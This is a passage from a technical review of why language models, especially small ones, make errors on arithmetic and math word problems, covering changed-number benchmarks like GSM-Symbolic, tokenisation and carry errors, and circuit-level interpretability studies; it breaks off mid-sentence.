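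The 83.24% is far above the symbolic scores of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of this model, which formulated only 45.7% of the problems in letters, or 56.7% with a chain of thought. Yet a chain of thought raised Llama 3 8B's score on the original problems by 64.8 points, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them. A correct answer nearly always requires the right method, so the test with letters must underestimate how often the model chooses the right method for an ordinary problem. When Chung and Toshniwal trained their model to write equations with letters, it scored 58.91% after recomputation, about 9 points less than with numbers. The low symbolic scores show that small models struggle to state a method in general terms, which is harder than finding the method for one set of numbers.

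Small changes to a story can still lead a model to the wrong method. When Qu and Gomes added an irrelevant clause to each problem, Gemma-2-9B's score with written steps fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. A neutral clause containing the same numbers lowered it only to 78.3%. The researchers traced the failures to the planning stage, where a calculator could not help.

On harder problems, method matters even more relative to calculation. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME and MATH as realistic stories. Qwen3-4B solved 70.4% of the AIME 2024 problems in their original form and 52.5% as stories. When the stories also gave some of the conditions indirectly, it solved 34.6%. In one such story, a gear must not exceed six rotations per minute, and the solver has to realise that each rotation takes at least 10 seconds.

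Cao and colleagues contrast their results with those of Cheng and colleagues. About 80% of the failures they examined came from misreading the mathematics in the story. But they examined only three models, all with at least 32 billion parameters, and only problems that the same model had solved in their original form. Selecting problems this way leaves out most cases where the model could not do the mathematics at all, which raises the share of misreadings.

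Their separate test of formulation does include small models. They asked each model to restate the story as an abstract mathematical problem, without solving it. Qwen3-0.6B did this correctly 42.8% of the time, Qwen3-4B 61.6% and Qwen3-8B 73.8%. "Formulation" covers less of the work here than it does for Cheng and colleagues, because a restated competition problem still needs a method of solution, whereas 12 × (50/60) only needs evaluating. When it had restated a problem correctly, Qwen3-8B solved it only 60.7% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 13.5%.

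## Changing the numbers in a problem

If the baker fills 7 trays with 36 rolls each instead of 6 trays with 24, the solution is still to multiply and then subtract. A model that solved the first version should therefore be able to use the same method on the second. When models score lower on problems with new numbers, there are three likely reasons. The new arithmetic may be harder. The original problems may have appeared in the training data, so that the models partly relied on memorisation. Or unfamiliar numbers may lead the models to choose the wrong method.

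Each explanation implies a different pattern of scores. If the model is making arithmetic errors, scores should fall further as the numbers grow, and recover when a program redoes the arithmetic. If the model memorised the original problems, scores should fall even when the new numbers are no larger than the old ones. If the new numbers disrupt the model's method for solving the problem, scores should stay low even with perfect arithmetic.

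### Common and rare numbers

In the earliest of these studies, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) varied the numbers in simple additions and multiplications. They tested three models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, trained on an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. Because the Pile is public, they could count how often each number occurs in it. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They calculated each model's average accuracy for each first number, then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of these numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth.

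With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the common numbers than for the rare ones. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Accuracy could differ even between neighbouring numbers, with a gap of more than 20 points between multiplications starting with 23 and those starting with 24. The rare numbers are rare only relative to the others, since even the least common occur millions of times.

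A model that had stored its products one by one would show this pattern, because common ones would have appeared more often in its training data, but a model with a general procedure could show it too. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37 by almost any method. A model may also read common numbers more reliably, which would make the same procedure more accurate. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that other factors may explain the correlation. The gap widened to 89.9 points when they ranked the problems by how often the first number occurs close to the correct answer. This measure is closer to counting stored facts, but products of small, round numbers would probably rank high on it as well.

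Their unit conversions show that the gap between common and rare numbers depends on the task. After eight examples, the same model converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no gap, since this only requires adding a zero. It converted years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, with 45.4% accuracy and a gap of 55 points. The model could apply a very simple rule to common and rare numbers alike, but this is little evidence of how it multiplies by 12.

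### GSM-Symbolic and the claim about reasoning

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of changed numbers in word problems, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They tested 25 models, most of them small, with a chain of thought. Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) solved 88.0% of the originals and 82.1% of the new versions. An instruction-trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters fell from 42.0% to 30.5%. The score of Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed.

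Changing only the names reduced accuracy much less than changing the numbers did. This is evidence that the models were not simply recognising the wording of the original problems, but it does not show whether they had memorised the original answers or found the new sums harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that language models cannot reason logically, which they define as taking logical steps towards a new goal. On this view, the models imitate solution steps from their training data, which works less well when a problem differs from those they were trained on.

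Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and found much weaker evidence of a fall. The 50 versions of a problem share a template, and some templates are much harder than others, so 5,000 answers carry less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would. Their analysis therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions at the usual 5% level. After a correction for running 20 tests, the fall was significant only for phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, which went from 60.0% to 39.7%.

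The other models may also have been affected, because a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a fall of several points. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop from 77.0% to 69.9%, for example, was not statistically significant. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, but this is weaker evidence of a general fall than it seems, because all the models had the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be easier than the new ones, nearly every model would do worse on the new ones, whether or not it could reason.

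Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that scores vary between sets of new problems. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 sets ranged over about 15 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, explains why this is unsurprising. If a model has an 82.1% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, luck alone will give its scores a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, and the actual figure for Phi-3.5-mini was 3.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner would not behave like a weighted coin, because it would either understand a problem or not, and changing the names would make no difference. That is a reasonable standard for understanding, but a model that sometimes makes arithmetic errors will fail the number test even if it always chooses the same method.

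The other main evidence for their claim was that adding an irrelevant detail to problems lowered scores by up to 65 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on three commercial models with newly written details. When it kept only the 117 of 945 problems whose added detail no sensible reader could think relevant, the models lost at most 2 points. It did not test any of the small open models from the original study, so the result does not show how much of their trouble with irrelevant details comes from ambiguity.

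### Larger numbers in the new problems

The new versions were harder in at least one respect, because they contained larger numbers. One of the original problems has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, making 62 toys in all. Its template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original problem. The ICLR Blogposts critique estimated the effect of the larger numbers from tests on plain additions. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers of about the original size, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points. This is one template out of 100, but the 4.5-point drop for Phi-3.5-mini is close to its whole reported fall of 5.9 points.

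Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the problems and found a clear shift towards larger values. At the point where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the new problems than in the originals. To measure how much this matters, they gave each problem a digit load, γ:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum runs over every whole number n written in digits in the question. Each extra digit adds about 1. For the original toy problem,

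γ = log₁₀ 31 + log₁₀ 8 + log₁₀ 9 + log₁₀ 62 ≈ 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 ≈ 5.14

One of the new versions has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, which gives γ ≈ 7.38. An instruction-trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters made a calculation error when it added the first three numbers, getting 158 instead of 148. It then made a method error by subtracting 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

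Accuracy was lower on problems with a larger digit load (γ) in four of the eight models whose accuracy had fallen significantly. For phi-2, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so moving from the original toy problem to the new version would cut those odds by almost half. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for γ, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

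Number size may not fully explain the fall in those four models. In Gemma 2B, the odds of a correct answer on a new problem were 0.42 times those on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. That small change was enough to make the fall no longer significant. In Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to account for much more of its fall. The measure is also crude, because it ignores fractions, the operations a problem needs, and how a model splits numbers into tokens.

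Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged arithmetic a minor factor. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. Over four calculations, a difference of this size would lower the score by about 2 points. They reported a fall of 7.9 points, so on their figures arithmetic explains only about a quarter of it. But in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, the same model's score fell by 3.4 points, and 2 points would be more than half of that. Gemma 2 9B is also better at arithmetic than many smaller models, so its results are a poor guide to theirs.

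### Answering in Python

A more direct test is to take the arithmetic away from the model. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, which a computer then ran. The model still had to choose the numbers and operations, but no longer had to calculate. They used two versions of this format and two new formats in ordinary prose. The "structured" formats first list the given quantities and what the problem asks for. Phi-2 gave the clearest results:

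| Answer format | Original problems | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chain of thought | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 |
| Simple prose | 45.0% | 37.0% | −8.0 |
| Structured prose | 63.0% | 46.0% | −17.0 |
| Simple Python | 63.0% | 66.6% | +3.6 |
| Structured Python | 66.0% | 63.8% | −2.2 |

The two structured formats make the fairest comparison because they have the same layout. With the new numbers, Phi-2's score fell by 17 points when it did its own arithmetic and by about 2 points when Python did it. Phi-2 evidently used the right method on many of the new problems but got the arithmetic wrong. Across all eight models, digit load no longer had a significant effect in either Python format.

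The table also shows that Python raised phi-2's score by 18 points on the new problems but by only 3 on the originals, so its arithmetic was much better on the originals. The smaller numbers in the originals explain some of this, but phi-2's fall under the standard format remained significant after the adjustment for γ. Perhaps the model had seen some of the original problems in training and remembered their intermediate results. Długosz and colleagues attribute its fall to weak arithmetic. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that calculates badly would benefit most from remembered results.

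The results for the other models are harder to interpret. In five of the eight, the significant fall disappeared in every new format, including the prose formats in which the model still did the arithmetic, so its disappearance cannot be attributed to Python. For two of these, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues suspect that the standard format triggered patterns learned from training data, though they accept that the models may just be sensitive to format. That sensitivity can be large. Llama 3 8B's score on the original problems fell from 55% in the standard format to 16% in structured prose, largely because it often gave no answer.

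### Numbers up to ten million

Shrestha and colleagues made number size the main variable. They selected 100 GSM8K problems whose numbers all had one or two digits, leaving out any with division or fractions because these could lead to absurd results such as half a person. They then replaced the numbers with new ones at six levels of size. Level 1 keeps the same number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the range grows tenfold with each further level, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In problems with multiplication, they enlarged only one of the two factors to keep the results manageable. In one original problem, a dance teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday. At level 6, these numbers become 3,124,213 and 7,832,129.

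Each level has 5,000 problems, with 50 versions of each original. When a model got one wrong, the researchers used GPT-4o to translate its solution into Python without changing the steps, then ran the program. If the program gave the right answer, they classed the error as "non-logical", meaning that the steps were sound and the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If the answer was still wrong, they classed the error as "logical", which is roughly a method error. They gave GPT-4o a list of the problem's numbers so that it could undo copying errors, but withheld the full text because GPT-4o tended to repair bad reasoning when given it. The researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

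The table gives both error rates for the seven small models, as a percentage of all answers. The last column shows the share of the extra errors at level 6 that were logical.

| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 | Logical share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 | 7% |
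| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 7.7 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 28.0 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 42.0 | 23% |
| Mathstral 7B | 9.0 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 18% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 23% |

Most of the errors added by larger numbers are in calculation. Llama 3.2 3B made non-logical errors in 1.9% of its answers at level 1 and 68.8% at level 6. But logical errors also rose in every small model, by between 4.5 and 14.2 points, although the correct method had not changed. With its arithmetic corrected, Gemma 2 2B would score 75.7% at level 1 and 61.5% at level 6. A calculator would therefore recover much of the accuracy this model loses on large numbers, but not all of it.

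Much of the rise came between level 1 and level 2, where logical errors increased by 1.4 to 6.6 points. This early rise matters more in practice because school problems often contain three-digit numbers but rarely seven-digit ones. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models trained mostly on small numbers, so that beyond a certain size all numbers are about equally unfamiliar.

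The logical errors take many forms. In one problem, Laurel gets 8,852,986 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 5,309,889 from her mother. A model doubled the first number correctly but left the friend's outfits out of the total. In another problem, 12,947,038 tadpoles hide under a rock, and the model added them to the number in view instead of subtracting them.

Some of these errors may still result from arithmetic mistakes. If a miscalculation produces an impossible result, such as a negative number of toys, a model may change its plan to avoid it. The Python translation would reproduce the changed plan and give a wrong answer, so the error would be counted as logical. The stories also become absurd at the higher levels, and a model might handle realistic large numbers, such as the populations of cities, better than millions of dance classes. The study does not separate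 these effects from a direct effect of number size on the choice of method. Its narrow margins of error, below one point for logical errors, reflect only the random choice of numbers, not the choice of the 100 problems.

Large numbers seem to make models less likely to use a correct method, but still able to find one. Shrestha and colleagues had four models attempt 100 problems at each level, up to 48 times per problem, with some randomness in their answers. On a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B used a correct method for 74 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. Over 48 attempts, it used one at least once for 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6. Some of these successes may be luck, given so many attempts, but the similar totals suggest that the model could still find the methods it used with small numbers. Two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, showed almost no rise in logical errors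 on a single attempt. O3-mini, which works through problems at length before it answers, wrote about twice as much at level 6 as at level 1.

Level 1 can also be used to test for memorised problems, because its numbers are new but have the same number of digits as the originals. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 18% of the originals and 24.3% of the level 1 problems, which could mean that it remembered some solutions. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini made logical errors slightly less often on the new problems. With only 100 originals, a rate of 18% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so none of these differences is strong evidence for or against memorisation.

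Shrestha and colleagues took calculations that the models had got wrong in their solutions at levels 1 and 2 and gave them to the models again as bare questions. The models did much better, and the researchers suggest that the models had memorised arithmetic in this plain form and could not use it as well inside a story. But the retest included only calculations that the models had got wrong, so accuracy could only stay at zero or improve. A fair comparison would also retest the calculations that they got right. Naganna and colleagues did test the same multiplications in both forms, and the smallest model was more than twice as accurate with a story as with a plain expression.

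## Patterns in wrong answers to plain sums

Memorising every sum of two three-digit numbers would take 810,000 stored answers, while column addition needs only 200 facts, the sums of each pair of digits with and without a carry. No model can store the answers to all long sums, so the kinds of errors it makes on them are a clue to what it does instead of recalling the answer.

Memorising answers is also slow. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) compared training on real sums and products with training on random answers, which a model can only memorise. The random answers took far more training, and the model reproduced only 87.8% of them even after 1,000 passes.

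Each way of getting an answer should produce its own kind of error. A model that recalls sums from a memorised table should fail on the pairs missing from it, whether or not they involve a carry. A model that follows a procedure unreliably should go wrong at the difficult steps. If tokenisation causes the errors, they should depend on the length of the numbers and on where the token boundaries fall.

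### Shifted numbers and near-miss carries

Bie and colleagues gave several models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. The models all have more than 8 billion parameters, and newer ones have superseded them. The study is still useful because it sorts thousands of wrong answers by type of error, and two types account for most of them.

- *Misalignment.* The answer fits a sum in which one number has shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. An answer counted as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would almost never happen by chance.
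- *Near-miss carry.* The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 10 + 19 the units make 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 39. In 11 + 19 they make 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 20.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
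| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Near-miss carries were the main problem for Claude Opus 4.1, while misaligned digits were the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the unexplained errors were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer.

Carrying itself does not seem to be the difficulty. A column that adds up to 17 also needs a carry, but the models made far fewer errors there than on columns that add up to 9 or 10. Only about a fifth of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so random gaps in a memorised table would not concentrate errors in those columns.

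### Tokens and misalignment

When a model misaligns the numbers in a sum, the size of the shift depends on how many digits each token holds. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which split numbers into groups of three digits, most often shifted a number by three places. The Google models, which split numbers into single digits, most often shifted it by one place.

Tokenisation also explains why GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three. With any other length, the last group has fewer than three digits, which changes the place value of the earlier groups. If the model gets this wrong for one of the numbers, it shifts that number out of alignment. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rise and fall in a three-digit cycle, while those of the Google models do not.

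Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had found a more extreme effect in GPT-3.5, a larger model from 2023. They gave it sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with and without commas. The commas force the model to group the digits from the right, as the sum 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536 shows:

| | Groups without commas | Groups with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
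| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Without commas, the answer's extra digit means that its digit groups do not line up with those of the two numbers being added. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, but extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help, so the gain came from the grouping and not from having more tokens.

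When the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either of them, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In virtually every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second group, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse interpret this regular error as a sign of a systematic but flawed method, which is a more plausible explanation than loosely matching remembered sums.

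Small models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, and newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so uneven groups of digits can only be part of the cause.

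### Carrying from left to right

A model writes a sum from left to right, but the first digit may depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that small models estimate the carry into each digit from only the next column to the right.

In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, and the answer must begin with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so there is a carry into the hundreds only if the units also produce one. The units add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that uses only the tens to predict the carry has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

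Researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on sets of 100 sums. Both models had trouble with the first digit of the answer when the tens digits added up to 9, whether the units carried into the tens, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142. They did well when a carry from the units stopped at the tens (236 + 125) or when the tens digits alone produced a carry into the hundreds (252 + 163).

Baeumel and colleagues also predict how often the first digit should be right. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the total is 9:

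(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

Gemma got the first digit right in 97.1% of sums without a worked example and 98.0% with one. Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The calculation that these scores appear to match closely is wrong to treat all 19 totals as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guesses on those should get about 95% right. Three of the four scores are higher than that. Even if all of Gemma's errors without an example were on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, it got only about 29% of those sums wrong, rather than the half expected from guessing. The models have trouble where the hypothesis predicts, but they seem to get some information from beyond the next column.

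With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger and is harder to predict. Four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3 from the units, which leaves the carry from the tens uncertain in 30% of random sums. As expected, accuracy on the first digit fell as the sums included more numbers.

The same weakness appeared in Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three digits in one token. Its accuracy dropped sharply at the thousands digit on sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds into the thousands. The limit therefore seems to depend on digits rather than tokens.

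Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual explanation. They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, add three ten-digit numbers, and for each digit of the answer they calculated a "carry potential":

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after it, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

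On this account, the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. If Φ is close to a whole number, the noise can easily push the estimate to the wrong side of it. As expected, off-by-one errors peaked near whole numbers, and the best fit gave noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With that much noise, the error rate would be almost zero for Φ = 1.51 and about 34% for Φ = 1.98. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. The fit covers only off-by-one errors, so it does not show what share of all errors comes from noisy carries.

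The two explanations predict different error rates for some sums. In both 250 + 140 and 254 + 145, the tens add up to 9, so a model that looks one column ahead would have to guess the first digit of each. But Φ is 0.90 for the first sum and 0.99 for the second. With noise of 0.05, the error rates would be about 2% and 42%. These rates would fit Gemma's results better, since it did not always guess when the tens added up to 9, though the noise estimate comes from a different model and a harder task.

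Near-miss carries also appear when small models write out their steps. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports them in the addition steps of models trained on four-digit multiplication, including Gemma 2 2B.

### Multiplication

The noisy-carry account does not explain errors in multiplication. *Close enough?* tested five small models on 16,991 products, from single digits to three digits by four. For Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, the fitted noise curve predicted error rates less accurately than a flat line.

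When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity (odd or even) for that digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the baker's problem, where 6 × 24 is 144, it would be more likely to answer 124 or 164 than 134. A carrying error in long multiplication has no obvious reason to be off by an even number, so a slip in that method doesn't easily explain the pattern. The model may track a digit's parity separately from its exact value.

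But the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. It also has little to do with accuracy, since Qwen3.5-0.8B showed it less strongly than the 2-billion-parameter model and got more products right.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic and measured accuracy at each digit position. The models learned the first and last digits of products almost perfectly, but accuracy on some middle digits was below 10%. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on the leading ones, so a model can learn a shortcut for each. A middle digit depends on many digits at once. The pattern fits learned shortcuts, but long multiplication with occasional mistakes would also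 be least accurate in the middle, where there are the most partial products to add and carries to pass on.

The researchers therefore also trained the models on partial products, such as 12 × 30 and 12 × 4 for 12 × 34. If the models used long multiplication, this practice should have helped. But accuracy on the full products fell by 6.1 points for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama. This is some evidence that they don't multiply this way, though training on one narrow task can also make a model worse at another.

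### How errors build up with length

Bie and colleagues assume that a model slips at each near-miss carry independently with probability p, so it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 near-miss carries, and a 20-digit sum has about four. If p is 2%, a model would get 74% of 75-digit sums and 92% of 20-digit sums right.

To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 near-miss carries and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first mistake. The results were close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last near-miss carry. So a mistake seems about equally likely at most near-miss carries within a sum. Since every sum had 15 of these carries, the test does not show whether p stays the same as sums get longer.

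Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that models get long sums wrong because their attention is slightly imprecise, not simply because errors add up one by one. Attention is the mechanism that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. A long sum contains many similar tokens, since there are only ten digits, and the model has to attend to the right two or three. On this view, the wrong digits also have some influence, which grows with the length of the sum, and the model writes a wrong digit once that influence passes a threshold.

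They treat the largest such disturbance in a sum as a random vector with q components, whose typical size grows in proportion to the length c. The probability that it stays below the threshold, and that the whole answer is right, is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Roughly, q is the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this, for r = 0.0001, with a model that has a constant, independent chance of error at each digit. That chance is set to give the same accuracy at 100 digits.

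| Digits | Imprecise attention | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Imprecise attention barely affects accuracy on short sums but reduces it steeply as sums get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula for this decline on eight tasks with three large models, using about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. For ordinary addition, it fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did fit Pro when they made the model follow a set digit-by-digit procedure. They suspect that Pro otherwise uses different methods for sums of different lengths.

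To make attention easier, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit is labelled with its place. Flash then did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This supports the attention account more directly than a fitted curve does, although the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

The curves are weak evidence for any one cause. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured accuracy against length for five large models on addition and two other repetitive tasks. A formula that assumes independent errors fitted none of the 19 curves, but four other formulas all fitted about equally well. The researchers conclude that the mechanism "remains open". Raju and Netrapalli's formula fits equally well if the disturbance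 grows with the square root of the length, which would mean the small errors in attention are unrelated.

### Why the same errors can have different causes

A model can miss a carry whether it is calculating or relying on memorised sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, noted that the model often failed to carry a 1 and took this as a sign that it was calculating "rather than memorizing a table". But *Learning to Execute* (2014) had already described how a model could get sums partly right from memory, by learning all the sums of two-digit numbers and splitting longer numbers into two-digit blocks. For 1,267 + 2,358, this gives 12 + 23 = 35 and 67 + 58 = 125. Without a carry between the blocks, the answer is 3,525 instead of 3,625. A model that worked like this would get about half of all four-digit sums right, and each of its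 errors would look like a forgotten carry.

Errors are concentrated at totals of 9 and 10. This counts against this particular method, which would miss a carry from 12 as readily as one from 10. It also seems to count against slips in ordinary column addition, where carrying from 10 is no harder than carrying from 17. A total of 10 is a borderline case only if the model estimates the carry without working it out exactly. The evidence therefore favours a learned shortcut for addition in small models.

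However, false digit facts could produce the same concentration. If a model has learned that 1 + 9 = 9 but otherwise adds columns correctly, it will answer 29 to 11 + 19. Bie and colleagues look only at the first wrong digit, so they would count 29 as a near-miss carry, just like 20, the result of dropping the carry. A column total that is wrong by one changes the carry only when the true total is 9 or 10, so these errors would cluster in the same place. The other digits help to separate the two causes. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy dropped at the digit that receives the carry, which suggests that the column totals were usually right.

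Error rates also do not distinguish occasional slips from consistent faults. Wen and colleagues set Qwen3-4B to choose the most likely token every time, so it should give the same wrong answer whenever it is given the same sum. The "noise" they describe is variation in errors from one sum to another, which is not evidence of randomness inside the model. It could equally come from many narrow heuristics that fail on different combinations of digits.

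Better-designed tests can rule out some of these possibilities. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained tiny models on two-digit sums, then tested them on numbers below 100 in a three-digit layout, and then on real three-digit numbers. This separates trouble with an unfamiliar layout from trouble with carrying. But if two internal methods give the same answer to every sum, no such test can distinguish them, and researchers have to intervene inside the network.

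## How models compute sums internally

Most research on how models calculate internally uses short sums and versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. In one account, the model uses a large collection of approximate rules. In another, it represents numbers as positions on circles, and in a third, it uses a separate code for each digit. These accounts overlap more than they first seem to. The research has found neither a table of stored sums nor column addition.

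### Finding a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. To find one, researchers use activation patching, as Cheng and colleagues did with word problems, but they patch one component at a time. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) with Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For example, the model is given 226 − 68, but one component's output is replaced with the output that component produced for 21 + 17. The more this lowers the probability of 158 and raises that of 38, on average over many such pairs of prompts, the more the component matters.

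Llama 3 8B relies on only a few attention heads for arithmetic. One copies the first number to the final token, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, and multiplication needs 20. The MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, then produce the answer. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, could reliably identify the answer from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

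To check the circuit, they replaced the output of everything outside it with an average taken over many sums. They then calculated its "faithfulness":

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

N is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The subscripts stand for the model with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with everything intact. By this measure, the circuit in Llama 3 8B accounts for 96% of the model's performance on average. But the circuit includes all the MLP blocks, which make up most of the network, and the test used only sums that the model gets right.

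### A bag of heuristics

Each MLP block has thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds a fixed set of values to it. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the second half of Llama 3 8B to produce correct answers. They compared what activates each of these neurons with a list of number patterns, and 91% matched at least one. Some respond to a range of values, others to a remainder or to certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units.

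For 226 − 68, one neuron favours every answer between 150 and 180, and another favours every answer that ends in 8. Together they still allow 158, 168 and 178. Suppose a third neuron favours answers between 130 and 160, and each neuron has one vote:

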